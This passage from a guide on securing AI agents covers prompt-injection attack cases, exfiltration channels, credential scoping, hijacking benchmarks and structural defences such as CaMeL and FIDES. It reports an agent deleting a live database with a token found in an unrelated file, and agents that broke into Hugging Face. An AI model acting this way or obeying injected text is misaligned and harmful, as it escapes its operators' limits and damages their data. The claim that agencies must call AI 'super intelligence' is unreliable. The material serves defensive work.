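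Critics also argue that useful assistants need all three properties. People want an agent that knows their data, understands outside material and acts on both, which McKerchar calls "the architectural cost of usefulness". Meta concedes that its rule doesn't suit some background tasks, because stopping for a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta's main remedy is supervision, but Microsoft's testers often got around human approval. Designers can also split the work between sessions, or use patterns that separate reading from acting.

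Better models may weaken the case for the rule. Willison (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in a July 2026 evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode, which screens the agent's actions automatically. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or 4% if attempts within each of the 72 scenarios tend to succeed or fail together. Willison also doubts that screening can catch a harmful software package when installing it looks like a normal part of the job. For a shop that anyone can email, it still makes sense to limit what a successful attack could do.

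### Indirect outward channels

An agent can send data out without a messaging tool. A tool meant only for reading web pages can do it, because the address it requests can contain data. A search tool also sends data out, because the search provider receives the query and may pass part of it on. A link in the agent's output can send data when someone clicks it, and an image can do so as soon as a program displays it.

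Willison describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Opening the message could load an outside image, and the request for that image could leak links to the user's files. This risk is easy to miss because the user is allowed to see the data.

Attackers can also collect data through approved destinations. Salesforce restricted the sites from which its agent's output could load images, but one approved domain had expired and researchers registered it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's servers, where an attacker could receive files through their own account. Designers therefore need to check who can collect data at each address on a network allowlist.

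Designers easily forget logs because the harness, rather than the agent, writes them. If the harness records every email and tool result, the log becomes a second copy of the customer records, possibly with more readers than the original. OpenAI recommends minimising or redacting sensitive content in logs. McKerchar adds that planted text can take effect when another program, such as a log viewer, displays it. The data-flow map should therefore include every place where the agent's output is copied or displayed, and anything that programs load automatically when they display it.

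### Three ways to change the refund agent

The refund agent has every dangerous property in both tests. It reads email from anyone, it can look up every order and use the payment service, and it can move money and write to any address. Meta's article describes removing each property in turn from an imaginary email assistant, and the shop can do the same with the refund agent.

| Property removed | Changed design | Function lost |
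|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Logged-in customers choose an order and a reason from menus, and the agent sees no free text | Handling unusual problems and requests by email, which go to staff |
| Sensitive access | The agent answers general questions by email, without order records or the refund tool | Looking up orders and paying refunds |
| Changing state and communicating externally | The agent drafts replies and proposes refunds, and an employee carries them out | Immediate replies and refunds, at any hour |

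Menus protect the agent only if the lookup tool also leaves out delivery notes and any other text buyers typed. They also remove much of the need for an agent, since ordinary code can apply the 30-day rule to a menu choice. Taking away sensitive access protects customer records and money, but it stops the agent from doing its main job. The agent could still send spam in the shop's name, the kind of harm Willison had in mind when he objected to calling pairs safe.

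If an employee carries out each action, the agent can still interpret rambling emails. But checking 250 emails at two minutes each would take more than eight hours of staff time. The employee also has to look at the order itself, because a misleading email may have skewed the agent's summary.

The shop might try to save that time by letting the agent reply automatically, but only to the address on the order. Willison considers the outward channel generally the easiest property to restrict. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT does this by limiting outbound requests, which makes some functions unavailable. Restricting the recipient isn't enough for the shop, because a customer could ask about a stranger's order and receive the answer at her own address. The harness would also have to limit each session to the recipient's own orders.

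The shop would probably do best to combine two of the designs. Ordinary code can handle routine requests made through the menus, while the agent drafts answers to emails that don't fit the menu options. Staff then spend their time on the cases where a language model is useful and its mistakes are hardest to predict.

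## Granting tools, permissions and credentials

Under the shop's combined design, the agent still needs some access. To draft an answer about a cracked kettle, it has to read the order and pass its draft to an employee. The quickest way to set this up usually gives the agent far more access than it needs. For example, a developer in a hurry might connect it to the order database through the shop website's account, which can also change prices and delete customer records.

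Security engineers call this excessive agency. As OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it, it is the weakness that lets an agent do damage when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. The definition therefore covers a refund agent that misreads the shop's policy as well as one that a customer has tricked. OWASP identifies three root causes:

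- **Excessive functionality:** the agent has tools it doesn't need. For example, it only has to read documents, but the developer picks a ready-made tool that can also edit and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions:** a tool's account can do more than the job requires. A tool meant for reading a database might connect through an account that can also change records.
- **Excessive autonomy:** the agent carries out high-impact actions without any independent check.

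OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A malicious message tricks it into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding what it finds. The designer could prevent this with a tool that only reads mail, a login that only permits reading, or a rule that the user must press "send". The read-only login is the most robust of these, because the mail server enforces it even if the tool has a bug or the agent finds another way to use the login.

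OWASP's agentic list adds least agency, which TechRepublic describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, while least agency also limits what it can do there on its own. For instance, two agents might have the same access to a payment service, but one pays refunds itself and the other has to wait for an employee to approve them. Concern about excessive agency seems to be growing. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, it ranks third in OWASP's 2026 list for language model applications, up from sixth in 2025.

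### A procedure for deciding authority

A designer can decide an agent's authority in five steps. The order matters because a tool the agent doesn't have needs no parameters, credential or expiry date.

1. **Choose the fewest tools.** Start with none and add a tool only if the agent can't do its job without it. Remove any left over from trials. In the combined design, the refund agent needs to look up an order, propose a refund and draft a reply.
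2. **Narrow each tool's parameters.** An attacker who manipulates the model may control any field that the model fills in. The harness can fix the order number when it opens a case, so the lookup tool needs no parameters at all. The refund proposal needs an amount and a reason from a list, and the draft needs only text.
3. **Scope the credential.** The account behind the lookup tool should be able to read the item, price, delivery date and past refunds, and nothing else. Since an employee makes the payments, the agent needs no payment credential.
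4. **Limit the credential's lifetime.** It should expire when the case closes, or within minutes if the case stays open, so that the harness has to request a new one.
5. **Name the identity that acts.** The refund agent should have an account of its own, so that staff can find its actions in the logs and disable it without disabling anything else.

These steps limit which actions an agent can take, but not how many it takes. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the cloud company KloudStax, describes how agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. Thakker recommends ending a session when it reaches a cap on spending or running time. OWASP counts rate limits among the measures that don't prevent damage but reduce it, partly by giving staff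 more time to notice a problem.

More fundamentally, designers often can't predict what access an agent will need. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raised this as an open question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Granting broad access in advance avoids interruptions but defeats the purpose of the procedure. Asking a person about each new need risks what NIST's *Back to the Future* calls consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

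Software can sometimes grant access by rule instead. When the harness opens a case for order 4417, it can request a credential for that order alone. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of the OAuth standard for granting limited access, supports requests this specific. The shop can do this because its cases all follow the same pattern. A coding agent's tasks vary much more, so its designer will probably have to accept either broader access or more interruptions.

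### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can act under a person's login, its own identity, or both at once. Thakker bases the choice on whether the agent works for the whole business or for one person.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Name in the logs | Thakker's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's login | Everything that person can do | The person's | Never use it |
| Its own identity | Whatever its own account allows, no matter who is asking | The agent's | Use it for a job for the business |
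| Both | Only what both the agent and the person may do | Both | Use it for a task for one person |

Letting an agent use an employee's login is popular because it requires no setup. But if the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, nobody can tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent did it. NIST points out that this matters especially in finance and health care, where organisations must be able to prove who carried out a transaction.

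An agent that carries both its own identity and its user's can do only what both are permitted to do. Suppose a trainee at the shop may see only orders from one region, while an internal search agent may read orders from every region but change none. When the trainee uses the agent, it can only read that region's orders, even if the trainee is allowed to edit them. This stops the trainee from using the agent to see other regions' orders, which is one kind of confused deputy problem, but only if the database checks both identities. If the harness only logs the trainee's name, the agent still has its full access.

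Limiting access to what both the search agent and the trainee are allowed to see doesn't prevent misuse of that shared access. An injected instruction could still make the agent reveal an order from the trainee's own region. A user may also have permission to see several individual records but not a summary that an agent could make by combining them. Booth and colleagues asked how authorisation systems should handle this.

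The refund agent doesn't fit either of Thakker's categories well. It does a job for the business, so it should have its own identity. Thakker's example of such an agent sorts support tickets, and can read the whole queue but change only labels and routing. The refund agent, however, writes to outsiders, so an identity that covers every order would make it a confused deputy. The harness therefore has to tie each case to a single customer. It can do this by taking the order number from the email and addressing the draft only to the buyer on file. Someone who forges a buyer's email address then gains little, because the reply goes to the real buyer.

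### Short-lived credentials and proxies

Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. NIST warns that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. Thakker advises checking what is stored next to a short-lived token, because a refresh token, which a program uses to get new tokens, is a long-lived secret. Services can also require the sender to prove it holds a particular cryptographic key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. This doesn't help if the agent can use both the token and the key.

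A credential proxy, a separate program between the agent and a service, prevents leaks by keeping credentials away from the agent. The agent sends its request without a credential. The proxy verifies the agent's identity, obtains a short-lived credential for that call, attaches it and forwards the request. Some services accept only permanent keys, and Thakker considers a proxy the only way to keep those keys from the agent.

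But a manipulated agent can misuse a credential without seeing it. Suppose the shop later lets the agent pay small refunds, and sets up a proxy that adds the shop's payment key to any request the agent makes. An attacker then sends an email that gets the agent to request a transfer to a new account. The proxy attaches the key, so the payment service receives a valid request from the shop. Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy has used its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

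Thakker recommends restricting a proxy like any other powerful component, with a separate identity for each agent, least privilege and a list of approved destinations. The list wouldn't be enough here, because refunds and transfers may go to the same payment service. The proxy would also have to check the operation, and forward a request only if it refunds the order in the open case to the original card.

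A proxy can also expose credentials by forwarding the caller's own token from one service to the next, which gives attackers more places to steal it. If a secrets vault is on the same machine as the agent, the agent may be able to access it. Thakker bases these warnings on experience and doesn't measure how often such failures happen, but each warning follows from how credentials work.

### NIST's work on agent identity

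NIST is trying to turn existing identity standards into practical guidance for agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began this work in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper listed candidate standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper received more than 600 responses.

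In August 2026, NIST warned that organisations were repeating old mistakes with agents, such as sharing credentials and granting overly broad access. In September, it finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). In October, it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Every agent should have its own identity, which an organisation can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The rules about what an agent may do should be separate from how it chooses what to try, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy requires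 several of these measures together, including deterministic decisions about access.

NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", and the laboratory demonstration was being planned. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The NCCoE intends to end the project with a practice guide that includes example systems and build details. For now, designers can use the tenets as a checklist but have no tested NIST design to copy.

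Companies that responded to a separate NIST request about agent security broadly agreed with this approach. Okta, Cloudflare and others favoured unique credentials for agents, scoped authority and very fast revocation, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Several of these companies sell identity or security services, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the approach works.

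### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*), an agent deleted PocketOS's live database using a credential that nobody had meant to give it. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records, and it kept its database with the cloud provider Railway.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane writes that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. Deleting the volume required an API token, which authorises requests from other programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created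 the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also allowed the deletion of live data.

The agent sent Railway a single web request with the token, a delete command and the volume's identifier. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which contained the live database, without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so Crane lost access to those too. The most recent other backup he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

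The agent had written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it had been given. A model's explanation after the fact isn't reliable evidence of what caused its action. But the agent also quoted a rule that prohibited destructive git commands, which alter a project's version history, unless the user asked for them. The rule's purpose applied to deleting a volume through a web request, but its wording didn't, because that isn't a git command. A broader rule might have changed the model's behaviour, but it couldn't have blocked the request.

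Accounts of the damage differ because many were written before Railway recovered the data. Crane was still waiting for an answer from Railway more than 30 hours after the deletion, and the OECD entry reports "significant data loss". In Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups.

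The same statement explains the confusion about delayed deletion. Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups.

Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment within a project, but as Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens didn't limit which operations the holder could perform. A token for managing the live site's domains might therefore have been able to delete the live database. Only OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications,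 came with more detailed permissions.

| Safeguard | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| Written rules | No. The agent had them, and they couldn't block the request. |
| Token for domain changes only | Yes. Railway would have refused the deletion. |
| Token for staging only | Yes, but Crane couldn't have used it for the live site's domains. |
| Short-lived token | Yes, if it had expired before the agent found it. |
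| No credentials in files the agent could read | Yes. The agent would have had nothing to authorise the request. |
| Separate identity for the agent | Not alone. The agent could still have used the token it found. |
| Credential proxy | Only if it refused deletions and no copy of the token was within reach. |
| Rate limit | No. One request was enough. |
| Confirmation before deletion | Only if the agent couldn't supply the confirmation itself. |
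| 48-hour delay in the API | Yes, if someone noticed in time. The service might still have gone down briefly. |
| Backups at another site | They prevented permanent loss, but not more than 30 hours of disruption. |

Restricting how agents connect to a service doesn't help if they can also reach a more powerful credential. Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. But an agent that can run shell commands could still find an old token and call the API directly, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

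Railway's delayed deletion applies when someone deletes the volume, but an agent with full access to the database can destroy the data while leaving the volume in place. Another Railway customer accidentally deleted tables from inside a running database and asked for the same kind of recovery. Someone replied in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the two scenarios were very different.

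### Common mistakes

PocketOS's agent could use everything in its environment, including a token unrelated to its task. Developers often create this situation by running an agent under their own user account on their own computer. NIST warns that such an agent can impersonate the user and act with very broad access. This mistake is more dangerous with more capable agents, because they are better at finding and using forgotten credentials. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face discovered working credentials and shared access information with one another. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that METR's investigation found about 700 agents took part. It is safer to start with an environment that contains no credentials and add only what the task requires. This takes more work, and some developers will find it less convenient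 than their usual setup.

Sharing one credential among several agents gives each one more access than it needs. If a refund agent and a stock-control agent use the same database account, that account needs every permission either agent needs. An email that manipulates the refund agent could then get it to change stock levels. Both agents would appear in the logs under the same name, and staff couldn't revoke the refund agent's access without stopping stock control.

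OWASP recommends giving agents narrow tools instead of general-purpose ones. In its example, an agent that needs to write a file gets a dedicated file-writing tool, which doesn't let it run other shell commands. Similarly, a developer could give the refund agent a tool that returns four fields from one order, instead of one that runs any database query. Developers must write and maintain more tools this way, and the agent can't handle requests they didn't anticipate.

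Coding agents often need a shell. Thakker would let them run only approved commands, such as those that build and test the project, instead of listing forbidden ones. An approved command can still run unapproved code, because a test command runs whatever is in the tests and the agent can edit them. Designers therefore also need to limit the files, networks and credentials that any program started by the agent can reach.

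Permanent access for a temporary task is easy to overlook because nothing goes wrong when the task ends. Crane's token kept working after the domain changes it was meant for. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, warns of identities that remain after an organisation retires an agent, and of "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same. Replacing the model behind an agent could cause this drift. An expiry date removes access that people forget to revoke. If the shop lets the refund agent search older orders during a product recall, the credential for that search should expire when the recall ends.

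## Keeping untrusted content from steering the agent

Narrow permissions limit what a manipulated agent can do, but they don't prevent the manipulation. The refund agent still has to read email from strangers, and one of those emails could get it to propose a refund the shop doesn't owe. A developer can try to recognise and remove malicious instructions, or can arrange the system so that text from outsiders has little or no influence on what the agent does.

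### Why detection gives no guarantee

A filter examines incoming text and blocks or edits anything that looks like an injection. No filter can catch everything, because whether a request is malicious often depends on the sender's authority, which the text doesn't show. "Please send the refund to my new card" might come from an honest customer or from someone who has stolen her order number.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls a 99% detection rate a "failing grade" in application security because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026) that filters that stop nearly every attack in a fixed test set let many more through once attackers adapt. Filters also remove harmless text that the agent needs. Two of the four filters in that study cut the share of tasks completed by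 a quarter to a half on every model.

### Large tests of agent hijacking

An attacker hijacks an agent when an injection gets the agent to carry out the attacker's task. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studied hijacking with AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich developed. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each test, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and content the agent reads while working on it contains instructions to do something harmful.

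CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on the rest. The best one succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. Repeating the attacks raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

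Gray Swan later hosted a much larger test, a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). CAISI, the UK institute and several AI companies took part in the research. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a screen. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave no sign of it.

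The participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that at least one attack worked on every model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports a similar overall rate from an earlier competition, with more than 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models.

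A rate of 0.5% means roughly one success in 200 attempts, which is little protection for an inbox that anyone can write to. But participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones resist attacks better.

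### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model remains vulnerable. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees, and each makes some tasks impossible.

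With an *action selector*, the model reads a request and picks from a fixed list of actions, which ordinary code carries out. The results go directly to the user, never back to the model. The shop might allow three actions: send the order's status, send a returns form, or pass the email to staff. Instructions hidden in an order record would have no effect, because the model never reads the record. A malicious email could still make the model choose the wrong action, so every action has to be safe for any sender to trigger. The agent can't do anything the developer left off the list, and because the model doesn't see results, it can't look up a delivery date and then decide what to do about it.

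In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any tool results. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to her boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add another action or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. The protection is weaker if the planned tools are flexible. An agent that plans only to find and move files could still move confidential files to a public drive. The pattern doesn't work for tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent finds. It also doesn't help if the attack is in the user's request.

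For large collections of documents, designers can use *map-reduce*. A separate copy of the model, without tools, reads each document and returns an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. Ordinary code, or another model that doesn't see the documents, combines the answers. Suppose the agent is looking for invoices to send to the accounts department. A malicious file can trick the model into counting it as an invoice, but it can't change how the agent treats the other files or where it sends them. Because each copy reads only one document, the agent can't compare documents, for example to notice that two contracts contradict each other.

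*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced the *dual-model* pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The harness stores the quarantined model's output in a named variable, such as "summary-1". The privileged model can then have the harness email the variable's contents to the user without seeing them. An injection therefore can't give the privileged model instructions, but it can still corrupt the variable, for example by replacing an address that the quarantined model was supposed to extract. The pattern also rules out tasks where the privileged model has to understand the text before it can choose an action, such as working through a to-do list on a web page.

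In *code-then-execute*, the model turns the request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. The program can call tools and quarantined models, and it can contain loops and conditions, which make it more flexible than a fixed plan. For instance, it can specify what to do if a delivery was more than 30 days ago. An injection can affect which branch runs or alter text that passes through the program, but it can't add a new branch. However, the agent can't handle a situation that the program doesn't provide for.

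*Context minimisation* protects against attacks in the user's own message. The model converts the message into something like a database query, and the harness deletes the message before the model writes a reply. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tells it to offer a huge discount, that instruction is no longer in the context when the model presents the price. The customer's message can still distort the query, and any untrusted text in the results can still affect the reply. The agent also can't tailor its answer to details that the query left out, such as why the customer needs the car by Friday.

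### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is Google DeepMind's worked-out version of code-then-execute. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), partly to fix a weakness in the dual-model pattern. In Willison's example of this weakness, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may extract the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the privileged model will have the document sent there even though its plan is correct.

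CaMeL would handle the same request in four stages.

1. **Extracting the program.** The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no untrusted data. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. **Reading the notes.** The program passes the notes to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return a value of a specified type, such as an email address.
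3. **Labelling values.** A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value that depends on other values inherits their labels, so an address from the notes is as untrusted as the notes themselves.
4. **Checking policies.** Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy for sending email might accept only recipients the user already trusts. If the address fails the check, CaMeL can block the email or ask the user.

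The "capabilities" in the name are these labels. They differ from Hardy's capabilities, which were tokens that granted access to a file.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two protections in CaMeL. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs but can't introduce new tool calls. CaMeL achieves this by writing the program before it reads any untrusted data. The second comes from policies that limit where the program can send particular data. Without a policy on recipients, CaMeL would still send Bob's document to the attacker.

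Someone has to write and update those policies. If they are too strict, CaMeL's frequent questions can cause consent fatigue. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python's dynamic typing and error handling make it difficult to analyse a program's data flows before running it.

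CaMeL also trusts the user's request. In Anthropic's internal exercise, the user pasted in a malicious prompt, which CaMeL would have turned into a program as it does with any request. Only a policy on the cloud credentials could have stopped the theft.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s for tracking where a program's data comes from and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

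Two rules determine the labels of anything the agent derives from several inputs:

- The result is trusted only if every input is trusted.
- A person may read the result only if she may read every input. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sets of permitted readers for two inputs, the result's readers are *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂. For example, data from one file that Ann, Ben and Cal may read and another that Ben, Cal and Dee may read is open only to Ben and Cal.

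Before each tool call, the harness can apply policies to these labels. A *trusted action* policy allows an action with consequences only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted. A *permitted flow* policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Permitted flow alone wouldn't stop an injection from triggering an email, but it would stop the email from revealing data to anyone who isn't permitted to read that data.

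These rules soon block most of a simple agent's work. Once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it outputs is untrusted, so the trusted action policy blocks every later consequential action. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as in the dual-model pattern. Its planner, the model that chooses the actions, decides each step as it goes, whereas CaMeL writes a complete program at the start. The planner can read trusted results directly. It can also read the contents of a variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.

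Sometimes the planner needs only a small fact from an untrusted document, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can make the quarantined model answer yes or no, or choose from a short list, and the label records this restriction. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, which is too little for an instruction. A policy can therefore let the planner act on such an answer but not on free text. But an attacker may still be able to change the answer from no to yes.

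FIDES tracks direct flows of data but not everything an observer could infer. If the agent calls a certain tool only when a secret file contains a certain name, anyone who sees the call learns that the name is in the file. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would block too many legitimate actions.

### One refund email, step by step

Suppose the shop builds its refund agent on these principles. The trusted request is the shop's instruction to handle refund emails, and everything the customer writes is untrusted. A customer reports that the $40 kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked. Her email also contains hidden text with instructions for the agent to refund $500 and send the shop's latest orders to an outside address. She may have copied this text in by accident or added it on purpose.

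1. The harness stores the email in a variable, labelled as untrusted and readable by the sender and staff. Ordinary code finds the order number and fixes it for the case. The number also came from an outsider, so the designer has to make an explicit exception to trust it. The exception is reasonable because the reply can go only to that order's buyer and any refund goes to the original card.
2. The planner sees the shop's instruction and the variable's name, but not the email. It calls the lookup tool, which returns the item, price, delivery date and past refunds. These are trusted, and the buyer and staff may read them.
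3. The planner asks the quarantined model to choose a reason from four options: damaged, missing, unwanted or other. The model chooses "damaged". The hidden text could change this choice, but two bits can't specify an amount or an address.
4. The planner proposes a $40 refund, taking the amount from the order record. The harness checks the proposal. The amount is trusted, and the only untrusted influence is the choice of reason, which the policy allows. The proposal goes to an employee.
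5. The quarantined model drafts a reply from the email and the order record. The draft is untrusted, and its permitted readers are the customer and staff. The harness addresses it to the buyer on file, checks that she is a permitted reader, and passes the draft to the employee.

If a stranger had written about order 4417, only staff would have been in every set of readers in the last step, so the harness would have refused to address the draft to anyone outside the shop.

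The instruction to send out the latest orders fails because the planner never reads it and the quarantined model has no tools. But the hidden text could still make the draft promise $500. The customer is allowed to read the draft, so the labels don't block it, and the employee has to notice the promise. The system also doesn't verify whether the kettle was really cracked, so an honest complaint and a lie both produce the value "damaged".

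These steps are the same for almost every refund email, so the shop could write them once in ordinary code and use a language model only to choose the reason and draft the reply. This would be cheaper than having a model plan each case, and staff could test the sequence before using it.

### What the defences cost

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed results that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none succeeded against FIDES with policies enforced. With the policies switched off, 21 succeeded, about as many as against the best non-structural defence they tested. Hiding text in variables was therefore not enough, since the planner could still open them. When there was no attack, the agent completed a substantially smaller share of tasks in every environment.

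| Environment | Undefended agent | Simple agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies are meant to prevent. Other failures came from the model confusing variables or reading untrusted data unnecessarily, and a better model can reduce those. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

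Results from 2026 show the same trade-off for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code to AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the models. Two newer structural defences, Progent and ROPE, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. Peters-Gill and colleagues used an extended AgentDojo in which agents delegate work to each other. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%. A version that also kept labels on data passed between agents reduced it to zero, with a modest loss of completed tasks for the strongest models.

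*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to structural defences, because in practice a cautious company would make a person approve every consequential action an undefended agent takes. The paper therefore counts how often each agent needs approval, and introduces Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. Prudentia gives the planner the policies so that it can choose a plan that complies with them. It can also ask a person to vouch for a document once, instead of asking them to approve each action that depends on it. The following results are for GPT-5.

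| Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent that asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

The structural defences are clearly better on this measure. But Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks. They also assumed that a person would catch any malicious action that reached them, though tired reviewers may miss some.

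Running costs also rise because the system makes more model calls. With GPT-4o, Kolluri and colleagues estimate that Prudentia cost about four to ten times as much per task as a simple agent with policies, depending on the environment. The highest average was 6.3 cents per task. At that price, 250 emails would cost about $16, far less than paying staff for the eight hours needed to check them all. Agents that operate a screen may cost more to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL raised the number of tokens the models generated on 17 tasks from about 13,000 to 456,000, although the defended agent's total covers up to five attempts at each task.

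### The dispute over general-purpose agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs and limiting what untrusted text can affect. Companies that sell general assistants mostly combine partial defences. They train the model to resist injection, screen its inputs and actions, and restrict its environment. NIST's 2026 request for information on agent security in the Federal Register lists design patterns and "instruction hierarchy", which means training a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others.

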